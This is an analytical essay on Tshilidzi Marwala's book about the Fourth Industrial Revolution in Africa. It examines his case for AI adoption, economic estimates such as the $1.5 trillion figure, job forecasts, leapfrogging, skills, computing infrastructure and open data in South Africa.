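# Tshilidzi Marwala's "Closing the Gap: The Fourth Industrial Revolution in Africa"

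## What is the book, and what does it mean by a Fourth Industrial Revolution?

*Closing the Gap: The Fourth Industrial Revolution in Africa* is a book for general readers by Tshilidzi Marwala, a South African engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI). The first edition came out in October 2020 and an updated one in 2022. Marwala argues that African countries must use AI and related technologies or fall further behind richer economies in income, industry, infrastructure, health and education. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularized the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution", usually shortened to 4IR, for a period in which AI, robotics, biotechnology and other technologies merge and transform society. Critics such as Moll (2023), in *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, deny that this revolution exists.

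### The author and the Commission

Marwala, born in 1971 in the village of Duthuni in Limpopo province, finished a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000. His thesis used neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, to identify faults from vibration data. He later became a professor of electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand, moved to the University of Johannesburg in 2013, and ran it as vice-chancellor from January 2018 to February 2023. In those years the university was one of South Africa's chief promoters of the 4IR, and in March 2019 its council resolved to put more than 500 million rand into the subject over five years. Since March 2023 Marwala has been rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution.

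In 2020 he was also deputy chair of South Africa's Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a government appointment that matters a good deal for how one reads the book. President Cyril Ramaphosa had promised a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission" in his 2018 State of the Nation Address, and officials renamed it while they were planning it. The Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services published its terms of reference that December in the *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018).

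The Commission's main task was to write an integrated national strategy, with detailed measures for sectors such as agriculture, finance, mining and manufacturing. It was also to advise on research, skills, infrastructure, small businesses and the digital divide, and to propose ways to check whether the measures worked. It was not asked to decide whether a Fourth Industrial Revolution was happening, which the concept document accompanying the terms of reference described as "globally recognized".

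In April 2019, Ramaphosa appointed the commission's thirty members, who came from business, labour, research and start-ups, and he chaired it himself (South African Government, *President Cyril Ramaphosa appoints Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution*). The Government Gazette published their report on 23 October 2020, shortly after Cabinet approved its publication (Mzekandaba, 2020, *It's time for a revolution*). The book came out the same month, and one of its opening chapters is about the national strategy that Marwala was helping to write.

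The book also overlaps in content with the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations presented by Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020). In the report, the commissioners told a history of steam, electricity and semiconductors much like Marwala's, and regretted that South Africa had not taken a full part in it. They added an opening about Mapungubwe, a southern African kingdom whose people were mining gold and trading it abroad by the twelfth century. Because Marwala worked on both the book and the report, agreement between them is weak corroboration. The book is best read as an insider's explanation of a policy he favoured.

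### Editions, structure and what is known of the text

Pan Macmillan South Africa published the first edition. Angus & Robertson's listing for *Closing the Gap* (2020) gives the publication date as 5 October, while another bookseller gives 20 October. The publisher dates the updated edition to 1 August 2022. That edition, Marwala (2022), *Closing the Gap, the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Africa*, has 233 pages and a foreword by Adam Habib, a South African political scientist who was by then running SOAS in London.

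Pan Macmillan's page for *Closing the Gap* lists an introduction, three chapters (on understanding the 4IR, automation and South Africa's 4IR strategy), four parts headed Industry, Data, Business and Society, and a conclusion. Marwala gave a fuller list of topics when he announced the book in a 2020 Business Report article, *Artificial intelligence and the end of history*. Under industry he named construction, nuclear technology, mining and aerospace, along with data privacy and security. The economic topics included taxation, banking and trade, and the society topics ranged from languages, ethics and democracy to the film industry, sport and memory.

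The book covers more than twenty topics in 233 pages, which leaves fewer than ten pages for each after the opening chapters. That is enough to introduce an application and explain why it might matter, but there is little room to test whether it works or estimate its cost.

The contents list also covers less of Africa than the title suggests. South Africa's is the only national strategy with its own chapter, and the publisher describes the historical part as an outline of South Africa's position in each earlier revolution. The chapters may well include examples from elsewhere on the continent, but the book is organised around South Africa. A Kenyan or Senegalese reader would have to work out how much of it applies to their own country.

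The book's full text is not freely available online, so anyone without a copy depends on sources that quote or describe it. The most useful is Baijnath (2021), a review of the literature on the 4IR and higher education that quotes the book with page numbers. Because that review is about universities, Marwala's views on curricula and skills are better documented than, for example, his chapters on mining or tax. A lay reader's review, EW Blog's *Closing the Gap a valuable tool to closing the knowledge gap*, describes the language as simple and the examples as practical, and reports a passage on pages 74 and 75 about China's home-grown internet platforms.

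Marwala has written and spoken about the same subjects in many other places, before and after 2020. For instance, he presented the book at a webinar in November 2020, which Daily Maverick's *Embracing the fourth industrial revolution begins with reforming SA's education system* (2020) describes. His remarks there are good evidence of his opinions, but they aren't evidence of what he wrote in the book.

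### The four industrial revolutions

Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, gives the standard list of the three earlier revolutions. The first ran from about 1760 to 1840, when steam engines and railways began to replace muscle power with machinery. In the second, which ran from the late nineteenth century into the twentieth, electricity and the assembly line made mass production possible. The third, called the 3IR or the digital revolution, began in the 1960s with semiconductors, the materials engineers use to make transistors and computer chips. It included mainframe computers, then personal computers, and then the internet in the 1990s.

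In *SA must connect to the fourth industrial revolution*, Marwala keeps the same order and credits the age of steam to Isaac Newton's laws of motion, which he says led to the laws of thermodynamics, and the age of electricity to Michael Faraday and James Maxwell. The link between Newton and steam is doubtful, because steam engines were pumping water out of mines about a century before the science of thermodynamics existed, and attempts to improve the engines helped to produce it.

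His boundaries between the revolutions also vary. In *The fourth industrial revolution and the prospect of human irrelevance*, Marwala assigned the electric motor to the second revolution, but in the 2020 article announcing the book, he described the third as the time when each machine got its own electric motor. Marwala (2019) gave his clearest account in an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization, where he wrote that automation was mechanical in the first revolution, electrical in the second and electronic in the third, and that in the fourth, AI makes the machines intelligent.

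Schwab's definition of the Fourth Industrial Revolution is wider than that. He dates its start to the turn of this century and says that it builds on the digital revolution, with a mobile internet, cheap small sensors and machine learning. He thinks it differs in kind from earlier revolutions because it fuses technologies across "the physical, digital and biological domains". For example, he describes designers who combine computer-aided design, 3D printing, materials engineering and synthetic biology to make objects that can grow or change shape. Such an object is at once software, a manufactured product and a living thing, and no single older industry would have produced it.

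Schwab also distinguishes the 4IR from "Industry 4.0", a German term from 2011 for factories in which machines and computer systems coordinate production among themselves. He treats these factories as one part of the larger change. Marwala uses the two names interchangeably in his 2018 article, and Baijnath cites page 25 of the book for the same usage.

In the article announcing the book, Marwala called the 4IR "the age of intelligent machines", and the publisher describes AI as the book's core concept. Elsewhere he repeats Schwab's language of merging physical, digital and biological systems, but gene sequencing and new materials seem to play only a small part in the book. Its "4IR" can roughly be read as the spread of AI, along with some other technologies.

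### Digitised infrastructure and intelligent infrastructure

If computers already belong to the third revolution, something has to mark off the fourth. Marwala answers this on pages 12 and 13 of the book, in a passage that Baijnath quotes at length. The digital revolution, he writes, was about digitising infrastructure, and the 4IR is about "reconstructing our infrastructure to be intelligent". He adds further contrasts:

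- The third revolution gave people computers; the fourth gives them computing systems they can talk to.
- The third automated production; the fourth brings machines that can repair themselves.
- The third used digital computing; the fourth blends it with quantum computing, which exploits the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations faster.

In his reply to Moll, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived*, Marwala (2023) restated this distinction almost word for word and cited the book.

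An electricity transformer illustrates the first contrast. Transformers raise or lower voltage so that power can travel long distances and then enter a house safely. They are expensive, and when one fails, customers can lose power. In an undigitised grid, a technician drives out to read the gauges. Once the transformer is digitised, sensors send its temperature and load to a control room every few minutes. The operators still have to work out what the readings mean, perhaps with the help of an alarm that goes off above a fixed temperature.

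The intelligent version uses the same sensors but adds a program that engineers have trained on past readings from many transformers, some of which later broke down. The program picks out combinations of readings that tended to come before a failure, even when no single reading looked alarming. When a working transformer starts to show a similar pattern, the utility gets a warning and can repair it before it fails. Marwala's 2019 article describes such a system that the University of Johannesburg had built. He lists the gains as smaller inventories, better efficiency and lower costs.

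The example supports his case well, because the change is real and a power utility would pay for it. It also shows how much the fourth revolution depends on the third, since the prediction would be impossible without the sensors and the data link. The method was not new in 2020, as Marwala had used neural networks to identify faults for his doctorate twenty years earlier. The main changes since then were in the amount of data, the computing power and the number of places using such programs.

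His other contrasts are weaker. Predicting a fault is different from repairing it, and in the transformer case people still do the repair. Quantum computers were experimental in 2020 and had no part in the routine running of grids or factories, so his contrast involving them was a forecast.

### What "AI" meant in 2020

In the 2019 article, Marwala considers a machine intelligent if it can analyse data and find "insights beyond the obvious". This definition is loose, since what is obvious depends on who is looking, but it describes the AI that most organisations were using at the time.

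Most of it was machine learning, in which a person supplies examples instead of writing the rules as in ordinary programming. The computer adjusts a mathematical model until the model's answers match the examples. In his 2018 article, Marwala names credit scoring as one use. A bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and whether they repaid. The program finds which features went with repayment and scores each new applicant. It doesn't understand money or the applicant, and if the records are unrepresentative, the scores will be too. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It needs far more data but works better on images and sound, which is why Facebook could label the faces in people's photographs.

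In the same article Marwala sorts AI into three types: machine learning, "soft computing" that can manage with little data, and "computational intelligence" that imitates biological systems such as ant colonies. Specialists disagree on the boundaries, and neural networks could fit any of the three. He gives clearer examples from his own university, where researchers had built systems to identify epilepsy from brain activity, look for blood clots in images of the lungs, and monitor dams and bridges with low-cost cameras. Each system did one job and typically produced a label, a score or a warning.

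Both editions of the book appeared before chatbots were in wide use. OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the updated edition. The book's list of contrasts includes computing systems one can talk to, which are easiest to picture as voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which Marwala mentions in his September 2020 article. He opened that article with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues a given piece of text. The Guardian had used it to produce an opinion piece on why people need not fear AI, and he found the result pompous and not altogether convincing.

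## Why does Marwala say Africa must adopt these technologies, and does the argument hold?

Marwala's case for AI in Africa is mainly a warning about falling behind. He has made different parts of it in different places.

1. African countries came late to the first three industrial revolutions, and the gaps in income and industry remain. This step is in the book, where, according to EW Blog, Marwala wants Africa to take a leading role after being a spectator three times.
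2. Machines will take over much of production, including work that needs thought. Marwala argued this in his 2019 article for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.
3. Countries that automate will produce more cheaply than those that don't, and will take their markets. Marwala has illustrated this in public remarks with South Africa's textile industry.
4. Africa can catch up fast, because its population is young and it can skip older technologies, or "leapfrog". He raised leapfrogging in a lecture in 2023 and the advantage of a young population in a 2025 article about Mozambique.
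5. African countries must therefore adopt AI. This is the book's conclusion, and he has repeated it ever since.

The first step of the argument is right about the gap. Output per worker in sub-Saharan Africa hardly changed between 1991 and 2024, while it rose steadily in most other developing regions, according to Finance in Africa's summary of the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 regional outlook. But industrialising late doesn't explain this by itself, since South Korea and China also industrialised late and closed much of their gap.

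Adopting a technology also does not bring quick returns. Primus (2026), in *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, points out that the large productivity gains from electricity came decades after its invention. She argues that such technologies tend to reward places that already have capital and infrastructure, and often widen gaps long before they narrow them.

### Textiles and the fear of being undercut

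The claim about undercutting is sound for individual firms. *Sizing the prize*, PwC's 2017 report on the economics of AI, warned that rivals could beat slow adopters on both cost and speed.

It is less clear that the argument holds for whole countries. If all of a country's industries are less productive than its rivals', its wages and currency fall until some of its goods are cheap enough to export. This makes people poorer, which is a serious harm, but a different one from losing every market.

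The decline of South Africa's textile industry doesn't by itself show that automation was the cause, because foreign factories can also undercut local ones by paying lower wages. If a South African machinist earns 200 rand a day and sews ten shirts, each shirt carries 20 rand of labour. A foreign factory could cut that to 10 rand by installing machines that let each worker sew twenty shirts for the same daily wage, or by paying 100 rand a day for the same ten shirts.

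The timing points to trade and wages. South Africa cut its tariffs on clothing and textiles steeply after 1994. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the international quotas limiting Asian clothing exports ended in 2005. Chinese imports rose so fast that the South African government imposed quotas on them in 2007. Some manufacturers moved across the border to Lesotho, where wages were lower and factories used much the same sewing machines.

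Sewing is also hard to automate, because cloth is limp and shifts under a machine. Spinning and weaving depend far more on expensive equipment, and a mill with newer looms has a real advantage. Automation abroad therefore probably explains some of the decline in textile mills but little of the decline in clothing factories.

Marwala makes the point better in *AI and Africa’s Future Of Work*, a December 2025 United Nations University article. He writes that poor countries used to grow richer through industry or outsourced services, and that automation is "erasing the labor-cost advantage" behind both. Here he treats cheap labour as the reason these countries won orders, which fits the history of textiles.

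This argument is also more worrying, and adopting the technologies would only partly solve the problem it raises. If robots become able to sew well, the countries with the lowest wages, such as Lesotho and Ethiopia, have the most to lose. Their factories could buy the same robots and perhaps keep their orders, but they would need few of their current workers. Governments had wanted garment factories largely for the jobs.

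### The $1.5 trillion figure

In a 2022 article, Marwala wrote that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 if the continent captured 10% of the global AI market. Three years later, the software company SAP was giving the same figure as its own estimate, as Press Portal's *SAP Highlights Africa’s Potential to Capture 10 Percent of Global AI Market* (2025) shows.

The arithmetic matches PwC's 2017 report, which estimated the worldwide gain from AI at $15.7 trillion in 2030, or 14% of world output. A tenth of that gain is $1.57 trillion.

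But PwC's $15.7 trillion is extra output across the whole economy, not the size of a market. Of that, $6.6 trillion comes from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more and better products. If a French bakery uses AI to waste less flour, the saving is part of the total, and no African company can capture it. PwC also cautioned that it had estimated the effect of AI alone and was not forecasting growth.

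The 10% share is also hard to defend. Africa produces about 3% of world output. AI4D (2024), a research programme on AI for development, put Africa's share of the value of AI at about 2.5%. PwC expected 70% of the gain to go to China and North America, and only $1.2 trillion to Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets combined. Marwala's figure for Africa alone is larger than that.

One can redo the sum with more modest assumptions. PwC's $1.2 trillion is 5.6% of the group's output. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) reports an African Development Bank estimate that AI could add $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current output. This implies that current output is a little over $3 trillion.

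| Assumption | Gain for Africa |
|---|---|
| Africa gets 10% of PwC's worldwide gain | $1.57 trillion |
| Africa gets 3%, in line with its share of world output | $0.47 trillion |
| Output of about $3 trillion rises by 5.6%, PwC's rate for the group | $0.17 trillion |

These are rough sums, since PwC worked in 2016 prices and African output will have grown by 2030. Even so, the result depends mostly on which share is chosen. On the first line, AI would have to add the equivalent of about half the continent's current output.

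Other estimates differ by even more. AI4D suggested that AI could add $2.9 trillion by 2030. *A Blueprint for a New Era of African Innovation* (Avni, 2024), written for Google, gave a figure of "over $30 billion", about a hundredth as much. When estimates from interested parties differ this much, none is a good basis for a national budget.

The most informative recent work is *Unlocking the Potential*, by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2026). It starts from measures of how far AI could affect each kind of job, then combines country estimates with different assumptions about how fast AI spreads. Three of the team gave the main result in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026). At current levels of preparedness, AI would add 0.2% to sub-Saharan output over ten years. With better foundations and wider use, the gain could reach about 4%. In a regional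 economy of roughly $2 trillion, those gains would be about $4 billion and $80 billion.

The low figure reflects slow adoption, the large share of people working in farming, and shortages of electricity, internet access and skills. Schindler and colleagues also warn that the productivity gap could widen if AI spreads elsewhere and African governments do nothing. This warning is close to Marwala's argument and supports it. But the high scenario depends on power lines and schools as much as on decisions about AI.

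PwC's estimates also support adopting AI, but they don't support the hope in the title *Closing the Gap* that adoption will help Africa catch up. The 2017 estimates put the gain from AI at 5.6% for the group that included Africa and 14% for the world. IT-Online reports that in PwC's newer research, AI raises world output by up to 15 percentage points over a decade and African output by up to 4.9. If that is roughly right, Africa would grow richer by adopting AI but still fall further behind in relative terms. It would presumably do worse by refusing.

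### Jobs

Marwala has answered the fear of mass unemployment with a forecast that machines would displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million. The forecast comes from the World Economic Forum, Schwab's organisation, whose researchers surveyed personnel and strategy executives at companies in 12 industries and 20 economies (*Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025*, 2018). The forecast ran only to 2022, the year of the book's updated edition.

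The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* describes the method behind the forecast. The companies surveyed had more than 15 million workers and expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The Forum then scaled these expectations up to all workers at large firms outside agriculture. The ratio of gains to losses is almost the same before and after the scaling, at a little under 1.8. The forecast that gains will exceed losses therefore reflects what executives in 2018 expected of their own companies.

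The Forum's 2025 edition also projects a net gain in jobs by 2030, with 170 million created and 92 million displaced. Those totals include the effects of ageing populations, the shift to clean energy and other trends, so they are not a forecast of AI's effect alone.

The bigger problem is that few Africans work in the kind of firm the 2018 forecast described. The FII Institute (2025) reports that 88% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are informal, mostly in low-value farming and services. AI is unlikely to replace a woman selling tomatoes in Lusaka soon, but she is also unlikely to get one of the new roles that executives expected.

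Marwala's reasoning also contains a tension. In the WIPO article he wrote that when earlier automation took over labour-intensive tasks, people moved to more cognitive jobs. But he called the present revolution "an entire paradigm shift" because machines are becoming intelligent. If he is right about this, the reassuring record of earlier revolutions is a poor guide to this one.

Marwala is less reassuring in the more recent United Nations University article. He says AI endangers clerical work, accounting and customer support, the entry-level jobs through which educated young people in African cities enter the formal economy. He expects AI to affect informal workers indirectly, through prices, productivity and new services.

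There is still little direct evidence on African jobs. In PwC's *On the brink of fourth industrial revolution*, Lullu Krugel, the firm's chief economist in South Africa, says that AI can create many more jobs than it destroys, but that the country risks leaving behind people with less access to technology. She compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, so her optimism depends on that comparison holding. If there is a larger gain, it is in helping existing workers produce more. The IMF economists writing for IPS mention informal firms managing their stock and farmers raising their yields. It is uncertain whether workers would get much of the benefit. The Institute for Security Studies' *Leapfrogging* notes that technology has often raised profits without raising wages or employment.

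### Can Africa leapfrog?

Telephones are the standard example of leapfrogging, and a good one. Most Nigerians never had a landline. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, records that Nigeria had about 553,000 fixed lines for 122 million people in 2000. It now has 91 mobile subscriptions per 100 people and still has fewer than one fixed line per 100.

Mobile money, which was built on the phone network, has the best evidence of helping the poor. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched its service, M-Pesa, in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send the money to someone in another town, who collects it from an agent there. The service works on a basic phone, and neither person needs a bank account.

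The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack surveyed Kenyan households repeatedly between 2008 and 2014 and published the results in *Science* in 2016. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents nearby with households that gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households, and had helped 185,000 women move from farming into business. Agents don't choose their locations at random, so the result depends on the two groups being otherwise comparable, but it is still an impressive effect for a single service.

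Several things made this possible without governments having to build much first. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the price of mobile technology in Africa fell by nearly 60% in the last five years of the twentieth century, and private companies built most of the networks. A phone also uses so little power that its owner can charge it at a shop.

Some uses of AI fit the same pattern. Schindler and colleagues report that advisory tools for farmers, including cheap text-message services, have raised yields and incomes by more than 10%. The AI runs on a remote computer, so the farmer needs only a phone and a signal. This is probably the strongest evidence for Marwala's optimism, because it concerns the poorest sector and technology that people already own.

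Leapfrogging is plausible where AI replaces a missing expert, but not where AI improves a system that hasn't been built, because someone has to build that system first. Predicting when an electrical transformer will fail, for example, doesn't help where there is no working grid. About 54% of Africans had electricity in 2019, and the Institute for Security Studies puts internet use at 33%.

Africa's young population supports the argument less than Marwala suggests. By 2030, sub-Saharan Africa will supply about half of the new entrants to the world's labour force, according to IPS, and they will need work whatever happens with AI. In his Mozambique article for the United Nations University, Marwala cites a study of Nampula province in which fewer than 15% of young people regularly used computers. Those who did had better literacy and numeracy, and he concludes that digital exposure promotes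 learning. That may be true, but children from better schools and richer homes are also more likely to have a computer.

Leapfrogging is also hard to reconcile with the warning about coming late. Africans got mobile phones cheaply because richer countries had already paid to develop them, so in that case lateness was an advantage. Phones also spread within the same three decades in which the region's output per worker stagnated. Output might have fallen without them, but a technology can reach nearly everyone, and help many, without raising average output very much.

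### Which risk is the main one?

Marwala's strongest language is about the danger of not adopting these technologies. He has warned of "the dustbin of history" for those who fail to adopt them, and he generally treats the harms of AI as problems to manage during adoption.

Marwala acknowledges that these technologies can do harm. In *The rise of machines and digital apartheid*, written while he was running the University of Johannesburg, he described facial recognition systems that discriminate against people of African descent. He also wrote that 4IR technologies were "decimating jobs and exacerbating inequality", and blamed this partly on technology being mostly privately owned. He proposed better education, skills matched to industry, and ethical frameworks, which are sensible remedies but don't change who owns the technology.

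Marwala discusses risk most fully in his Mapungubwe Annual Lecture of December 2023. In the published version, *Resistance Is Futile*, he begins with Schwab's idea of balancing promise and peril, then asks about "the peril of not embracing AI at all". He considers that danger profound for a country with South Africa's poverty and inequality.

As an engineer, Marwala describes balancing the promise and peril of these technologies as an optimisation problem with two goals. The best available choices lie on a Pareto frontier, where one can't get more of the promise without accepting more of the peril, and people have to judge which point they prefer. This framing is helpful because it allows for adopting AI in hospitals and refusing it in policing, for example. But Marwala doesn't estimate the promise or the peril in the lecture, and its title rather presumes that Africa should catch up. He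 lists job losses, bias, opaque decisions and new weapons, then moves on to what South Africa should do to adopt the technologies.

In the Mozambique article, written for the United Nations University in December 2025, Marwala still calls for "adaptation, not resistance", but he now says that AI could be Africa's greatest opportunity or its next great challenge, depending on preparation. He writes that without stronger institutions, AI could reinforce "enclave growth", in which foreign-led, capital-heavy projects have few links to the local economy. In that case, a country would have adopted AI without developing.

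By 2025, Marwala had also become more concerned about who controls the technology. According to EW Blog, he argued in the book that Africa lacked the skills and the common language to build its own rivals to Facebook or Google. In *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots*, Marwala (2025) writes that Africa can't lead in AI on borrowed infrastructure. The two claims don't contradict each other, since social networks and data centres are different things, but sovereignty has become a larger part of his argument.

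In 2026 Marwala urged caution about the systems themselves. "You are supposed to use it, always doubt it," he says of AI in *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, a UN podcast from Africa Renewal. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Accuracy Is Not Truth* that Marwala warned a University of Johannesburg conference that July against relying on probabilistic AI, meaning systems whose answers are only likely to be right.

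South African politicians still use the older framing. Deputy President Paul Mashatile said in November that the continent stood at a crossroads and had to start building and exporting its own AI (Patel, 2026, *Africa risks being left behind in AI race, warns Mashatile*).

According to Black Engineer, United Nations Development Programme staff drew on 26 national assessments from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that the main risk is unmanaged adoption of AI rather than a lack of adoption. AI is entering contracts and public systems before governments have the rules or skills to direct it. For example, a ministry may adopt AI when it renews its payroll software, without any official having decided to.

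## What does Marwala want done about skills, infrastructure and data?

Most of Marwala's practical advice is about the skills, infrastructure and data needed to prepare for AI. He gave much of the detail outside the book, in talks and articles between 2020 and 2023, and a good deal of it matches the Presidential Commission's recommendations. One reviewer disputes the book's passage on China's internet platforms.

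### English and mathematics before coding

When Marwala presented the book at the November 2020 webinar, he called teaching coding in schools "a wrong model". He wanted English, basic mathematics and logical thinking to come first. There is a good case for this order, because a pupil who can't follow a written instruction will struggle to write one for a computer, and programming languages change much faster than basic mathematics.

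The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution took a similar position. The commissioners preferred a curriculum that teaches "computational thinking" over sending devices to schools. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps that a person or machine can follow. A pupil can learn this without a computer, for example by writing rules for sorting exercise books by surname and having a classmate follow them exactly.

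South African test results support the worry about basics. In 2021, 81% of the Grade 4 pupils who took PIRLS, an international reading test, scored below its lowest benchmark, which requires finding plainly stated information in a simple text. In TIMSS, a similar test of mathematics, Grade 9 pupils averaged 397 in 2023, just below the lowest benchmark of 400. The scale's midpoint is 500, and most other countries tested pupils a year younger. These are the latest published rounds of both tests.

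Putting English first is harder to defend. Most South African children speak another language at home and have usually learned in it for three years before switching to English in Grade 4. In a study published in 2016, the economists Stephen Taylor and Marisa von Fintel looked at schools that had changed their teaching language, so that differences between rich and poor schools would not distort the comparison. Pupils who began in their own language later did better in English than those taught in English from the start, probably because a child who has learned to connect letters with sounds in isiZulu doesn't have to learn this again for English.

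Marwala could reply that English is the goal, whatever language a child starts in. That is fair, since South African universities teach mainly in English and most technical writing is in English. But on that view, early teaching in the home language is part of learning English well.

Home-language teaching isn't enough by itself, however. Children took the PIRLS test in the language they had learned to read in. Those who took it in African languages, many of whom attend poorer schools with few books, scored far below those who took it in English or Afrikaans. In 2025 the education department began extending home-language teaching, alongside English, to mathematics and science in Grade 4.

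### Retraining, degrees and graduates who leave

Marwala also wants workers to retrain, and in 2022 he called for degrees that mix science with the humanities. With such a degree, an engineer who builds a credit-scoring program would also have studied the society whose lending records the program learns from.

The commissioners proposed short courses for workers, designed with industry, whose certificates add up to a qualification. A machinist could take one, go back to work and return later for the next. This suits people who can't afford years of study, but the training is only worthwhile if there is a job afterwards, and about a third of South Africa's labour force is unemployed.

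University reforms reach even fewer people. The commissioners reported that only about 12% of pupils from the poorest schools go to university. At the launch of a national AI institute at the end of 2022, Marwala announced that AI literacy would become compulsory for every University of Johannesburg student (htxt.co.za, 2022). The institute was also meant to expand the teaching of robotics and coding, an aim that seems to conflict with what he had said at the webinar.

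Many of the people who do get advanced training then emigrate. In *The Perils of Acting Too Slowly in Embracing Artificial Intelligence*, Marwala (2023) counted the AI students he had supervised at two Johannesburg universities. Of 38 doctoral graduates, 24 had left South Africa, as had 24 of 46 master's graduates, or 57% overall. One professor's students are not a national sample, but the figures suggest that if training alone increased, some of the additional graduates would end up working in other countries. Marwala's remedies include better research facilities and ways for emigrants to share what they know.

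The newest programmes also aim at advanced skills. In *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, Whitehead (2026) reports that lecturers from five universities have joined a scheme for teaching advanced AI that Google's charitable arm pays for. *South Africa and China Plan AI Talent Centre* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South Africa is also planning an AI talent centre with China. These programmes may help keep researchers in the country, but they don't help children who can't read in Grade 4.

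### Electricity, connections and computing power

A nurse in a rural clinic might photograph an X-ray and ask an AI program to check it for tuberculosis. Her phone needs a charged battery, a signal and a data plan the clinic can afford. The image travels to a data centre, a building full of computers, where specialised chips run the program and send back an answer. She gets no answer if the power fails at the clinic or the phone mast.

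A country can use AI with modest equipment of its own, but it needs much more to build advanced systems. Developers may run thousands of chips for weeks, with steady power and cooling throughout.

The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and that only about 5% of its AI specialists have the resources they need for advanced research. Just 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and the United States and China have over 90% of them.

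In his 2023 article, Marwala called for investment in computing and praised Lengau, South Africa's research supercomputer, as one of the 500 most powerful in the world. Lengau ranked in the top 500 when it opened in 2016, but by the month he wrote, a machine needed more than 2 petaflops to qualify, and he gave Lengau's speed as just over 1.5. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. In theory, about two dozen of the AI chips that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022 could match Lengau.

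For ordinary users, distance from a network is no longer the main barrier. According to a World Bank draft cited by the commissioners, mobile broadband already reached almost all South Africans, so the remaining divide came mostly from price and quality. The same is true across the continent. According to the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, a little over a quarter of Africans used mobile internet in 2024, while nearly two-thirds lived within range of a network but did not use it. The UN's telecommunications agency, which counts every kind of connection, put internet use at a little over a third in 2025. Cheaper phones or better reading skills would help most of the people still offline more than additional masts would.

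Politicians can miss this gap if they rely on penetration figures. SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in South Africa's Presidency, spoke of "120% penetration" of smart and digital devices. A figure above 100% means that some people have several devices or connections, but many others may still have none.

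Building data centres also raises a question of priorities, since they use a lot of electricity and often water, and the commissioners themselves called decline in those two sectors the "single-biggest threat" to the country. President Ramaphosa, however, wants to use South Africa's capacity for renewable energy to attract data centres and export computing services, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*. Large customers could help to pay for new power stations. But if a foreign company owns the data centre, local start-ups may find computing services no more affordable than before.

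Business leaders have proposed a fund of 100 million rand to help start-ups with that cost, and the investor Andile Ngcaba has offered a quarter of the money (SAnews' *Business leaders propose R100m fund to accelerate SA's AI ambitions* (2026)). Ramaphosa has since announced plans for a fund of that size (Patel's *Ramaphosa announces R100m AI fund to back South African startups* (2026)). It would be worth roughly $6 million, enough to buy about 200 advanced AI chips at something like $30,000 each. Together, those chips would have several times Lengau's speed on paper, but the leading AI companies train models on more than a hundred thousand of them. The fund could help start-ups adapt existing models to local uses, but it couldn't pay for a South African rival to ChatGPT.

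### Data as a public asset

In 2022 Marwala called for governments to treat the data that AI needs as a public asset and to open up public-sector data. Governments hold records that no start-up could collect, such as clinic visits, rainfall, crop yields and bus journeys. If a health department published its clinic records with the names removed, a small company could train a program to help the department predict which clinics will run short of a medicine. Other companies could use the same records for other purposes.

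The commissioners had proposed much the same in 2020, with more attention to security. They wanted government departments to record data in a standard form, release anonymised datasets and strengthen the state's cybersecurity company. They also suggested exploring the appointment of a chief data officer. When their report came out, the communications minister stressed the benefit to small businesses (SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020)).

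Removing names doesn't always hide people, though. The American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that birth date, sex and postal code together could single out 87% of people in the United States. A clinic record showing someone's HIV status could do them serious harm if a neighbour or employer worked out whose it was. Governments can reduce this risk by publishing only totals, or by letting approved researchers work on records inside a secure system.

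Open data is also most useful to those with the most computing power. A foreign company can download a public dataset, train a product on it and sell that product to the department that supplied the data. One answer is a licence with conditions, such as the Nwulite Obodo licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped to write. Under it, people in developing countries can use a dataset freely, but users elsewhere are expected to share the benefits with the communities the data came from. Governments would have to enforce such terms against companies abroad, which is difficult.

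South Africa has made some progress by adopting a national policy on data and cloud computing in 2024 that includes open government data. Elsewhere in Africa, the Lacuna Fund has helped researchers build more than 75 open datasets on subjects such as farming, health and African languages, according to The Conversation. The evidence for Marwala's idea is strongest in cases like these, where people collected the data for a known purpose and agreed beforehand how others could use it.

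### Could Africa build its own Facebook?

According to EW Blog, Marwala describes on pages 74 and 75 of the book how China banned Facebook, Google, WhatsApp and Twitter for national security reasons and created its own versions, such as Baidu, WeChat and Weibo. He finds the security argument compelling, but says Africa can't do the same because it has no common language comparable to China's and lacks the skills.

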